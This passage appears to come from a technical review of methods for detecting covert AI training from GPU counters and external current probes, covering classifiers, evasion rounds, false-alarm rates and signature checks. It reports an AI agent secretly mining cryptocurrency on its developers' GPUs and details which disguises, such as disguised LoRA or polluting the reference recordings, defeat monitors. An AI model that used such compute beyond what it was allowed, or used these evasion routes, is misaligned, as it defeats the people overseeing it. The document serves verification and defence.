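The features go into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether memory use stayed above a certain level, and ends in a label. The trees differ slightly because the software builds each one from a random selection of the examples and features. Rahman and Tajdari combined the results of 400 trees into a probability that the window contains training, which serves as the window's score.

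For practical use, they propose two random forests in sequence. The first classifies the work as machine learning or something else. It uses every feature, because the absolute amounts of power and memory help to separate AI from other work. If the work is machine learning, the second forest classifies it as training or inference. It relies on the shape and timing of the signals and leaves out absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, because these depend heavily on the chip and the model. For example, 300 watts may be close to full load on one GPU and less than half on another.

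In a case like ROME's, a company would mainly need the first forest, because mining is not machine learning. It would need the second to enforce a ban on training.

### Why timing matters

A simpler detector might measure only arithmetic intensity and flag any chip in the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari tested this idea on an H100 GPU with 286 non-training configurations that varied in model, batch size and number format. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within the training range.

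The overlap was especially close when a language model was reading a prompt, a stage called prefill. This is expected because prefill and the forward pass of training are essentially the same computation on many tokens at once. Image-recognition models also entered the range when they processed enough images together. Generating text one token at a time remained memory-bound.

The 35% doesn't estimate how often the simple detector would raise false alarms in practice, because Rahman and Tajdari chose the configurations to look for overlap and used versions of GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, as their language models. But larger models also process prompts with a forward pass, so the overlap is unlikely to disappear.

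The classifier therefore also measures how activity changes over time. One of its measures is autocorrelation, which compares a signal with a delayed copy of itself. For power readings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, the autocorrelation at a delay of $k$ seconds is:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t+k} - \bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t - \bar{x})^2}$$

If power rises and falls every ten seconds, readings ten seconds apart are similar and $r_{10}$ is high. If it fluctuates at random, $r_{10}$ is close to zero. The classifier uses delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds for power, memory and utilization.

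One reading a second is too slow to properly capture a cycle shorter than two seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the cycle of a large training run at about one second, so the classifier could not follow the separate forward and backward passes of such a run. It would have to rely on slower changes, such as pauses to save the model, or on a distorted trace of the fast cycle.

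There is some independent evidence that the timing of training is distinctive. The workshop paper *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a detector built only from power recordings of Llama language models being trained on a single GPU. The detector measures how far a new recording is from those examples. Training runs with Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the examples, while inference and the training of an image-recognition network were further away. A detector of this kind may therefore recognize the training of language models without recognizing training in general.

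### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar chips

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. No run supplied windows for both building and testing the classifier. Shorter windows made little difference to accuracy, which was still 98.15% with five seconds of readings.

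These figures cover disguised and undisguised runs together. The classifier had usually seen other runs with the same disguise, so the figures don't measure how well it handles new disguises. In a separate test on undisguised work, the researchers left out one workload at a time, trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the missing one, with an average accuracy of 97.6%.

Another method based on decision trees did almost as well as the random forest, but logistic regression, which adds up the readings with fixed weights, reached only 89.8%. No such sum separates training from other work as well as the trees do, so the trees must be using combinations of readings. This makes it harder to explain to an accused customer or employee why the classifier flagged a particular job.

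To see whether the method worked on unfamiliar hardware, the researchers built the classifier from recordings on eight GPU models and tested it on undisguised work on a ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and above 99% for the other, the B200. Gangwal and colleagues had found that a signature from one processor was useless on another, but they had used only one processor to build it. Rahman and Tajdari had similar trouble with recordings from a single GPU. A classifier built on a consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on a data-centre chip, though accuracy between data-centre chips was generally above 90%.

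Many of the GPUs in the test were closely related. The two A100s differ mainly in their memory, and the H100, H100 NVL and H200 belong to the same generation. Leaving one of them out was therefore an easier test than a new design would be. The classifier made mistakes only on the B200, the only data-centre chip of its generation in the collection. A verifier would be wise to record some known workloads on each new generation before relying on the classifier.

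The classifier also made no mistakes on new undisguised runs when it had examples from all nine GPU models. This seems inconsistent with the 3.06% false-positive rate, since nobody had disguised the inference or the non-AI work. The higher rate probably comes from a classifier that had also learned from disguised training. If the examples include training that resembles inference, some real inference will look suspicious, so a verifier who wants to catch disguises may have to accept more false alarms.

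### How many alarms would be real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common hidden training is. If $\pi$ is the share of windows that contain hidden training, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, that share is:

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a cluster is reserved for inference and 10 of 10,000 windows contain hidden training. With a detection rate of 98.9%, the classifier catches about 10 of them. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags about 306 of the 9,990 permitted windows. Only about 10 of the 316 alarms, or roughly 3%, are real.

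In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of the flagged windows were training. This share is higher than in the example because most of their runs were training, while hidden training in the example is one window in a thousand. The classifier and its error rates are the same in both cases.

A thousand GPUs produce 10,000 30-second windows every five minutes, so a security team would face about 306 false alarms in each five-minute period. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of the measured rate. A higher threshold could achieve this, but Rahman and Tajdari do not report how much training the classifier would still detect at that rate.

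A real fleet would differ from this example in several ways, some of which would help the verifier. False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. If one inference service resembles training, the classifier may flag it in window after window, and a security team could investigate it once and then exclude it. The verifier can also easily filter out isolated mistakes by waiting for several flags from the same job, as Kimpson does with the current probe.

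Other differences would make the problem harder. The measured false-positive rate comes from 537 runs of inference and other permitted work, which cannot represent everything a large company does. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test inference for many users at once or the processing of large data sets. Both are common in data centres. The detection rate could also be much lower. With the disguise that was hardest to detect, the classifier would catch about 4 of the 10 hidden windows, and the share of alarms that are real would fall to 1.4%.

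The example also assumes that nobody has permission to train on the cluster. If half of the windows contained approved training, the classifier would correctly label about 5,000 windows as training, and no threshold would separate the 10 windows of hidden training from them.

### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier over five rounds, acting as both attacker and defender. In each round, they devised new ways to make training look like inference or non-AI work, targeting the current classifier's weaknesses. They then added recordings of these disguises to the examples and built a new classifier. By the end, they had 20 families of evasion strategies, some with several variants.

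Once the classifier had examples of a strategy, it detected that strategy 100% of the time. This is useful against an adversary who copies a published method, but a capable adversary would look for a new one, so two other tests are more relevant. In the first, the researchers took the classifier from before each round and tested it on the strategies they had just devised to defeat it. In the second, they gave the new classifier examples of every strategy except the one under test. Detection rates varied widely between strategies, so the table gives the lowest and highest in each round.

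| Round | Classifier from before the round | New classifier, with the tested strategy held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | at least 99.6% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The results in the right-hand column improve until round 4, which suggests that training on some disguises helps the classifier recognize others. But this test is easier than the one in the middle column, because the training examples include other strategies from the same round, which may closely resemble the missing one. The middle column represents the case where someone designs a new disguise for a classifier already in use. In that test, the classifier detected at least one strategy less than 60% of the time in each of the first three rounds.

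In round 5, unlike in the others, the attacker could examine the classifier's internal workings. Some of the resulting strategies escaped the round 4 classifier 94% of the time. A new classifier still detected only 42.6% of training in the hardest family when it had no examples of that family. The training in this family was a form of LoRA, whose short optimizer update leaves little to detect even before it is disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured a GPU's current with an external probe, also had the most trouble with disguised LoRA.

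The held-out detection rate averaged 95.2% over the 18 families that did not depend on inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% over all 20. These averages give every family equal weight, as if an adversary chose a disguise at random. A well-informed adversary would choose one of the five families that the classifier detected less than 90% of the time. The best choice that required no inside knowledge had a detection rate of 59.1%.

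Inside knowledge of a classifier may be more common than Rahman and Tajdari imply. They call it a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating a regulator and stealing its classifier. But two governments that distrust each other would probably both insist on examining a classifier before accepting it as a check on their compliance with a treaty. Inside a company, an AI agent that can read the security team's code may also be able to read the classifier. An adversary without such access could still practise on a similar classifier, since Rahman and Tajdari have released theirs.

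A detection rate of 42.6% might still be enough to expose a long job. If the classifier flagged a random 43% of the job's windows, a verifier who looked at whole jobs would notice within minutes, because permitted work has only 3% of its windows flagged. But if the 42.6% is an average over one variant that the classifier nearly always catches and others that it nearly always misses, an adversary could run one of the others for days without being noticed.

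Training on several GPUs was much harder to hide. With the strategy held out, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it in all four families. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the gradients and weights that GPUs have to exchange as they train. None of the nine counters directly measures traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs, so the classifier must be detecting it through its effects on other readings, such as power and utilization. This finding is encouraging for regulators, who care mostly about very large training runs, but less useful to a lab worried about an agent briefly using one GPU.

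### Can the energy of training be hidden?

Rahman and Tajdari think defenders have a lasting advantage because training takes three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens. They expect energy to become more important to the classifier as evaders learn to defeat its other features.

This argument is weak partly because the verifier lacks a count of tokens, and partly because a chip that is training and a chip that is only running forward passes can use equal energy if they are busy for the same length of time. Suppose a GPU draws 600 watts whenever its arithmetic units are fully occupied. A forward pass over one batch takes one second, and a training step on the same batch takes three. In an hour, the GPU can do 3,600 forward passes or 1,200 training steps. Training uses three times as much energy per batch, but in both cases the GPU draws a constant 600 watts and uses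 0.6 kilowatt-hours.

The claim about tokens also fails for some inference. It compares a forward pass with a full training step on the same batch, which is a fair comparison for prefill but not for decode. Suppose a model has 10 billion two-byte weights and runs on a chip that can read 2 terabytes a second from memory and sustain $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. To generate one token for a single user, the chip must read all 20 gigabytes of weights, which takes 10 milliseconds. Training takes six operations per weight per token, so each token needs $6 \times 10^{10}$ operations, or 0.3 milliseconds. Generating a token therefore takes over 30 times as long as training on one, and uses more than 15 times as much energy even if the chip draws half as much power while generating. Inference uses less energy per token than training when the chip serves a few dozen users or more at once,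 because each read of the weights is shared among them.

In practice, inference tends to draw less power than training. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres that support this, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume it in their simulations. But the difference is an average over a typical mix of prefill and decode. Prefill draws more power than decode, so the power draw of a service that mainly reads long documents and gives short answers could look much more like that of training.

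Rahman and Tajdari's design does not depend much on the energy argument either. The forest that separates training from inference ignores absolute power levels and relies on shape and timing, which a disguise can alter. If the extra energy could not be hidden, the forest should do better with power levels than without them. They left power levels out partly because an evader could imitate the usage levels of inference.

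There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that hiding training requires more computation. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight evasion strategies in simulated power recordings of a whole data centre. Their detector, which tracks the repeating pattern of training steps, withstood all but one. In small training experiments, that strategy required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. An operator using it at the largest scale would need to obtain up to several times as many chips, which might be impossible to do in secret.

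The deterrent may be weaker for an AI agent, which does not pay for the compute it uses. If disguise triples the length of a job from two hours to six, the company pays for the extra four hours. The longer job gives the company more time to notice that a GPU is occupied, but only if somebody compares GPU use with the approved jobs. Gangwal and colleagues' assumption about miners is similarly limited, because it holds for an attacker who wants as much profit as possible but not for one who would accept less to stay hidden.

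### What the experiments left out

Rahman and Tajdari did all of their runs on a single machine with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. The biggest training runs use thousands of GPUs in many machines, connected by a different kind of network. The researchers expect such training to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication. Their results with several GPUs support this, but they have not tested it at that scale.

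The experiments also used only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020. AI chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have different counters, so each would need new recordings and perhaps new features. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI, and an adversary who can rewrite the low-level programs that run on the GPU might have more options.

For an AI company, the most important omission may be reinforcement learning. The paper lists ordinary supervised training, training across several GPUs and LoRA among its undisguised training runs, but no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning jobs mix inference with training, as in ROME's case and the Athanor campaign, so it is unclear which label would be correct for a window from one of them, or which label the classifier would give.

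Every result depends on the counters being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari ran the monitoring software themselves, so their accuracy figures apply to a regulator's inspection only if a separate safeguard stops the operator from forging the counters.

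## Classifying work from a current probe outside the GPU

Because a GPU's operator can forge its counter readings, Rahman now plans to use sensors outside the GPU as well. According to Manifund's grant listing for that work, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, an evader could insert false readings by exploiting weaknesses in Nvidia's software libraries or in any operating system that runs alongside the workload.

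A probe on the GPU's power cable avoids that software because it sends its measurements straight to a recorder that the verifier owns. The verifier then has to protect the probe, the cable and the recorder instead of trusting the chip's own telemetry.

A probe can also be much faster, taking millions of readings a second. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source power meter, puts the refresh rate of Nvidia's built-in power readings at about ten times a second. A probe's advantage in accuracy is less clear. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which energy readings from the GPU were off by as much as 73%, but that comparison involved older GPUs and a meter for the whole computer. Rahman and Tajdari found that GPU readings agreed much more closely with their meter at the wall socket.

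### Detecting mining from magnetic fields

Researchers first used outside sensors of this kind to look for cryptocurrency mining. A current $I$ in a long, straight cable produces a magnetic field of strength

$$B = \frac{\mu_0 I}{2\pi r}$$

at a distance $r$, where $\mu_0$ is a constant. When the current changes, the field changes with it, so a sensor can follow the current without touching the cable. Gangwal and Conti (2019), in *Cryptomining cannot Change its Spots*, used the field to detect covert mining on CPUs. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MagTracer*, did the same for GPUs, with a $3 sensor in a prototype that cost about $40.

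MagTracer's sensor sits on the outside of the computer's case and sends its data to a small separate computer, so an intruder who has taken over the monitored machine cannot alter the readings. A miner has the GPU repeat the same calculation in large batches, and each batch produces a pulse in the magnetic field. On one older Nvidia GPU, the pulses come roughly 1,500 times a second. The frequency depends on the GPU, so MagTracer estimates a likely range from the chip's specifications and looks for a sharp peak within it.

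Xiao and colleagues tested 14 consumer GPU models from Nvidia and AMD. MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining recordings, each about a second long, with a false-positive rate below 0.7% on every model. The 80 permitted tasks included 13 deep-learning training tasks. Of the 80, 36 kept the GPU more than 99% busy, so MagTracer was detecting more than high GPU use.

When the team built the detector from recordings of one GPU model and tested it on the other 13, the average detection rate fell to 83.3%, and on one model it was 49%. The detection rate also fell below 50% when a very demanding program shared the GPU with the miner. That could matter in a case like ROME's, where the agent mined on GPUs that its developers were using for training.

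### Recording an H200

Telling training from inference is harder than finding a miner, because training and inference share much of their computation. Gargiulo and Kulp tried to tell them apart with a Rogowski coil around the power cables of a single H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. A Rogowski coil is a loop of coiled wire that closes around a cable, so it can be installed without cutting the cable. A changing current in the cable induces a voltage in the coil, and electronics convert that voltage into a measurement of the current.

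The probe registers only fluctuations in current, at frequencies between 34 Hz (cycles per second) and 30 MHz (million cycles per second), because a steady current induces no voltage. It cannot measure the GPU's total energy use, so the method cannot identify training by the extra energy it needs for each token.

The two researchers made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million samples a second. Of these, 680 cover 17 open-weight language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three forms of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches before it updates the weights. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory, multiplying matrices and idling.

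Apart from some of the gradient accumulation runs, a model's training and inference recordings used the same batch size and text length, so the classifier could not succeed just by learning that training tends to use bigger batches. The inference consisted only of forward passes over a batch of text, as in prefill. This made the test harder in one respect, because prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. But the experiment did not cover decode, which takes up much of the time of a chip that serves a chatbot.

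### Why the optimizer update is visible

The voltage on the cable is nearly constant, so the current rises and falls with the GPU's power draw. To follow the chip's activity, Gargiulo and Kulp calculate an envelope, which measures how strongly the current fluctuates from one moment to the next. They divide the recording into frames of two milliseconds and take the root-mean-square current in each:

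$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} i_j^2}$$

Here $i_1, \dots, i_N$ are the samples in one frame. The envelope stays high and fairly flat in the forward and backward passes, then dips during the memory-bound optimizer update until the next forward pass begins.

The depth of the dip can be expressed as

$$d = 1 - \frac{\min_t \bar{e}(t)}{\mathrm{median}(e)}$$

where $\bar{e}(t)$ is the average of the envelope over 20 milliseconds. If the current never goes quiet, $d$ is close to 0. If it almost stops fluctuating for 20 milliseconds, $d$ is close to 1. A counter that refreshes every 100 milliseconds cannot follow a change this short, but the probe can register a single update.

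Other events also cause dips, including idle time and the pauses Wang and colleagues recorded when a model was being saved. The frequencies within a dip help identify its cause. During an update, most of the remaining signal is at low frequencies, whereas an idle H200 gives off mainly high-frequency noise.

### How fast the probe needs to be

Almost all of the useful signal was below 20 kHz (20,000 cycles per second). Higher frequencies made up about 0.4% of the signal's power in the forward pass, the backward pass and inference, and 1.5% in the optimizer update. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

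A rough calculation shows why the frequencies are so low. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers processes a batch of 4,096 tokens. At two operations per weight per token, the forward pass takes about $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations. A chip that sustains $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second finishes it in about 130 milliseconds, or 4 milliseconds per layer. A pattern that repeats every layer has a frequency of about 250 Hz, and one that repeats every training step has a lower frequency. The chip's circuits switch more than a billion times a second, but the components that regulate its power supply probably smooth out most changes that fast before they reach the cable.

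The sampling rate affects the cost of monitoring. At 10 million samples a second and two bytes per sample, one GPU produces 1.7 terabytes of recordings a day. Gargiulo and Kulp repeated their analysis at lower rates, down to 38,000 samples a second, which would produce less than 7 gigabytes a day. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Some of that difference may be chance, because accuracy did not fall steadily with the rate. The lowest accuracy was 92.1%, at 76,000 samples a second.

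Kimpson measured another H200 model with a similar probe and found that 99.3% of the variance in a training recording was below 20 kHz. A verifier could therefore use a much slower and cheaper recorder than the one in the original experiment.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar models

The classifier is a pair of random forests, arranged like Rahman and Tajdari's. The forests use 30 features. Of these, 22 describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and 8 describe how its envelope varies over time, such as how often it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the current.

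On language models that it had not seen before, the classifier labelled 97% of recordings correctly, with a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. F1 combines two measures for each class of work. Precision, $P$, is the share of recordings with a given label that deserve it. Recall, $R$, is the share of recordings in the class that receive the label. Their combination is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

which is high only if both are high. Macro-averaging takes the plain average of the scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so each class counts equally however many recordings it has.

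Macro-averaging is useful here because 510 of the 930 recordings are training. A classifier that labelled everything "training" would be 55% accurate, but its macro-averaged F1 score would be only 0.24, because it would score 0.71 for training and zero for the other two classes. The real classifier scored 0.955, so it did well on all three classes, though probably a little less well on the smaller ones.

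Kimpson later reanalysed the same recordings with 25 features and 200,000 samples a second, and reached 90.8% accuracy and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.891. The lower sampling rate cannot explain the whole gap, since Gargiulo and Kulp scored 0.930 at a rate slightly below Kimpson's. Their 97% therefore seems to depend partly on how they processed the signal.

The result is also not directly comparable to the 98.2% that Rahman and Tajdari report for counters. They tested only whether a chip was training, and they pooled runs, some of them disguised, from nine GPU models. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished three classes of undisguised work on one GPU.

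Neither result shows how many false alarms a verifier would face. In the earlier example of an inference cluster, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. The probe experiment includes 420 recordings of work other than training. Even if the classifier had made no mistakes on them, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 0.7%, because zero errors in $n$ independent trials gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about $3/n$. The recordings are ten repetitions each of 42 workloads, so they provide less information than 420 independent recordings would.

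### Four evasion strategies

Gargiulo and Kulp then played the role of an operator who modifies the training program to look like inference. They tried four evasion strategies on all 17 models, which produced 680 more recordings. For each strategy, they built a hardened classifier whose training examples included recordings of the other three strategies but none of the strategy being tested.

The hardened classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the strategies. It detected between 48% and 88% (95% interval over the models) under the fourth, a disguised form of LoRA. The classifier averages its features over the whole recording, and the update in this kind of training is too brief to change those averages much.

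The researchers therefore added a rule that changes a recording's label from "inference" to "training" if the recording contains a deep dip with mostly low frequencies. This raised detection of disguised LoRA to at least 98%.

This improvement is less certain than the other results. The researchers set the rule's threshold using only undisguised recordings, but they designed the rule to fix a weakness they had already found, so disguised LoRA was no longer an unfamiliar strategy. They also chose the threshold so that the rule would add no false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and counted false alarms on others, the rule added some.

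Disguise also slowed training. On the four models for which the researchers measured speed, disguised training processed 28–69% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning of the same model. Reducing speed by a fraction $p$ makes a job take $1/(1-p)$ times as long, so the disguised jobs would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. For disguised LoRA, this comparison understates the slowdown, because ordinary LoRA is usually much faster than full fine-tuning. Three of the four strategies slowed training least on the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, but four models are too few to show whether the slowdown keeps shrinking as models grow.

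### One GPU and four strategies

The experiment shows that training can be identified from an H200's supply current, at least when one workload runs continuously for the whole recording. It is weaker evidence of how a monitor would perform in a data centre, where jobs start, stop and share chips. The tested workloads did not include reinforcement learning or cryptocurrency mining. The researchers also adjusted gradient accumulation for three of the larger models so that a complete cycle, including its update, would fit into five seconds. The detection rates therefore provide little evidence about recordings that contain no update.

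A classifier built on one H200 may not work on other chips. MagTracer and the counters both did worse on unfamiliar GPUs when the examples came from a single GPU model. Examples from many types of GPU largely solved the problem for the counters and might do so for a current probe, but nobody has published such a test. The experiment also doesn't cover training across several GPUs. The exchange of data between chips could make training easier to recognize, as it did with the counters, or it could add pauses that were absent from the classifier's examples.

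The four strategies are also few compared with Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families, and Gargiulo and Kulp describe them as offering initial insights, not a comprehensive test. They never held out a model and a strategy together, although a real evader could easily combine an unfamiliar model with an unfamiliar strategy. Hardening also led to false alarms. When Kimpson built the hardened classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied it to new ones, it labelled all permitted prefill as training.

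### Access and upkeep

The parts for a single probe are cheap. Manifund lists a Rogowski coil at $150 and, at $200, a converter that digitizes signals from several sensors, while an H100 costs around $30,000. Installing probes throughout a data centre and keeping them secure is a much larger undertaking.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that precise checks might require a sensor for every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Measuring each chip separately may also mean redesigning the server, because many data-centre GPUs plug into a circuit board and have no cable of their own for a coil to go around. Even when a GPU has its own cable, the coil may miss part of the current, as Kimpson's probe missed what the GPU drew through its slot on the main circuit board.

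The verifier then has to make sure nobody tampers with the sensors. Baker and colleagues suggest enclosures that show if they have been opened, with regular inspections of a random sample. The operator, meanwhile, worries that a foreign sensor inside a data centre could be used for spying or sabotage. Both sides would therefore have to examine the design, and inspectors might have to read the recordings on site under supervision.

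One sensor per server rack would be simpler, but it would mix the signals of many chips. Kimpson and colleagues expect that real agreements will rarely allow a probe on each GPU. They think a verifier is more likely to get a meter for a rack or a whole facility that takes about ten readings a second. At that rate, the meter could track the rhythm of a large training run but not the fine detail in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. Baker and colleagues also think workload classification can only supplement other checks, because a label such as "training" is too coarse for enforcing rules about particular kinds of development.

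An AI company that monitors its own agents doesn't need to negotiate access to the machines. Probes would be most useful to it on machines where an agent might obtain an administrator's credentials. On other machines, the counters are probably trustworthy enough, and reading them costs almost nothing.

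## Checking a GPU against its declared work

The classifiers built by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp both did worst on disguises missing from their training examples. In November 2026, Kimpson used a current probe to test the signature check, which learns only from recordings of the declared work and flags anything unlike them. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tested this kind of check with signals measured outside the chip.

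The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways to check compliance with AI treaties. They imagine a country that wants to show its chips are not doing prohibited work without revealing its models or data. Foreign inspectors could apply a classifier they had built at home, but the country's models, software and even chips might differ from the examples it was trained on. A government willing to train more slowly could probably also make training look like inference.

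Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors can then confirm which workload is running, such as one language model answering requests on 128 GPUs, and record its signature. After they leave, the chips' activity has to stay close to one of the recorded signatures.

The access would be a serious concession, since inspectors might see valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors could live on site for a time, with limited communication home. Inspectors would also need access again whenever the operator introduced a workload with a new signature. Scher and Thiergart thought this would be manageable because a large share of AI chips will probably serve a few popular models. They were less sure how much a single workload's signature varies, and Kimpson's experiment provides some of the first evidence on that.

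### How the check works

Kimpson used one H200 GPU and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idle time. Kimpson first recorded about 57 minutes of it, spread over several days, and divided the recordings into five-second windows. For each window, software calculated 25 features adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

The next step is to fit a model to these windows alone. Kimpson chose an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. To build each of its 500 trees, the software takes a random sample of the windows and splits it again and again, each time choosing a feature and a dividing point at random. An unusual window tends to end up alone after a few splits, while a typical one stays with similar windows for longer. The score of a window $x$ is

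$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c}$$

where $\bar{h}(x)$ is the average number of splits it takes to isolate $x$, and $c$ is the number expected for a tree of that size, about 10 with Kimpson's settings. A window that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and more unusual windows score closer to 1.

Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of declared windows fall below it, using separate recordings from another day, about 14 minutes each of decode and idle. The windows used to fit the model would have given too low a threshold, because the model fits them more closely than it will fit future declared work. The threshold was 0.629, which corresponds to isolating a window in about seven splits.

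The software monitors the GPU continuously, scoring a new window every second. It raises an alarm when three out of five windows are flagged, and ends the alarm after five windows in a row are below the threshold.

### Results with a complete reference

Kimpson recorded 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours. Some contained training disguised in one of five ways. Two of the disguises mixed training with permitted inference on the same chip, and the other three altered the timing or power draw of the training itself. The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under every disguise, although its model was built without any examples of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows on a separate test day.

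The test day also included 188 complete episodes, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in which training was hidden within declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Three flags take about three seconds to accumulate, so the check must usually have flagged the first windows that contained any training. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, but Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor flagged at most a fifth of the windows between episodes. The monitor still caught all 188 when Kimpson moved the threshold or changed the number of flags needed for an alarm.

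The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Only 28 minutes were decode, and none were prefill. The false alarm came while the GPU was idle, at a rate that would produce about 120 an hour across a thousand idle GPUs. The monitor raised no false alarms during decode, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour (Kimpson's 95% upper bound), or 6,300 an hour across a thousand GPUs.

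The gap between permitted and hidden work was also narrow. In the disguised run that most resembled declared work, the lowest window score was 0.658, compared with a threshold of 0.629. Random variation in the recordings used to set the threshold could plausibly have raised it to 0.641.

The recording equipment may also have affected the threshold. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to measure properly, and such frequencies show up as false lower ones. This hardly matters during training, but on an idle GPU the false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one, and the idle recordings largely determined the threshold.

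The experiment leaves out disguised LoRA, the strategy that both earlier classifiers handled worst. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise after studying the detector. The high detection rates for individual windows come from recordings that were available to Kimpson during development, so only the false-positive rates and the monitor's results are fully held out. It is unknown whether the check works on larger models or several GPUs at once. The closest evidence comes from the simulated data-centre power recordings of Kimpson and colleagues, whose detector also uses a threshold based on declared work.

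### Two classifiers that disagreed

For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled recordings of training and other work from the same GPU, leaving out each kind of disguise in turn. The classifier did almost as well as the signature check. It caught every training window under four of the five kinds of disguise, and 76% in the worst run of the fifth. Its false-positive rate on decode was 1.5%, and as a monitor it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode.

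These were ideal conditions for a classifier, because its examples came from the GPU it was monitoring and included the declared work. To test how a classifier built from somebody else's recordings would do, Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and method, one with disguised training among its examples and one without. The table gives the share of windows in Kimpson's recordings that each classifier labelled "training".

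| Work on Kimpson's GPU | Classifier built without disguised training | Classifier built with disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Permitted decode | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Hardest run of training mixed with inference | 0% | 100% |

A verifier who tested the classifiers only on undisguised training and decode would have thought both were perfect. Both also met the standard Kimpson had set for using them on the new recordings, which was to flag at least 80% of undisguised training and at most 20% of declared work. The second classifier met it only because prefill made up just a sixth of the declared windows. On a service that mainly reads long documents, it would have raised false alarms almost constantly.

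It is surprising that prefill caused so much trouble, since all of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples resembled it. The examples of disguised training may have made the second classifier more likely to flag anything close to inference. Model size may also matter. Gargiulo and Kulp's smallest model had 4 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as Kimpson's, so Kimpson's could process the same batch much faster and its activity would repeat at different frequencies.

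A difference in hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Kimpson made 300 more recordings following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, using the same GPU and probe as the main experiment, and built another classifier from them. This classifier also flagged all the prefill and caught only 0.6% of the hardest hidden run. Kimpson concludes that a classifier is not guaranteed to recognize permitted work that was missing from its examples.

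### Loud and silent failure

The signature check has the same weakness. It depends on its reference, the recordings used to fit the model and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson damaged the reference in several ways to see how the check would fail.

When the reference contained only decode, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day. The monitor also flagged every window of prefill. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the monitor is useless but the verifier can see that something is wrong. It could happen without any cheating, since inspectors might record only decode if the chip did nothing else during their visit.

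In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so it looks exactly like a working monitor. Kimpson produced one by leaving idle time out of the recordings used to fit the model but keeping it in those used to set the threshold. The model gave idle time high scores because it hadn't been fitted to any. The threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all the declared windows in its own recordings, so the idle time pushed it above the scores of hidden training as well. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also stopped flagging prefill, which hid the mistake of leaving prefill out of the reference altogether.

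An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the reference is being recorded. When Kimpson added recordings of training to the reference, the monitor began to miss hidden training, and its alarms on declared work did not increase. A verifier therefore can't treat the absence of alarms as evidence that the operator is complying.

### Protecting the reference

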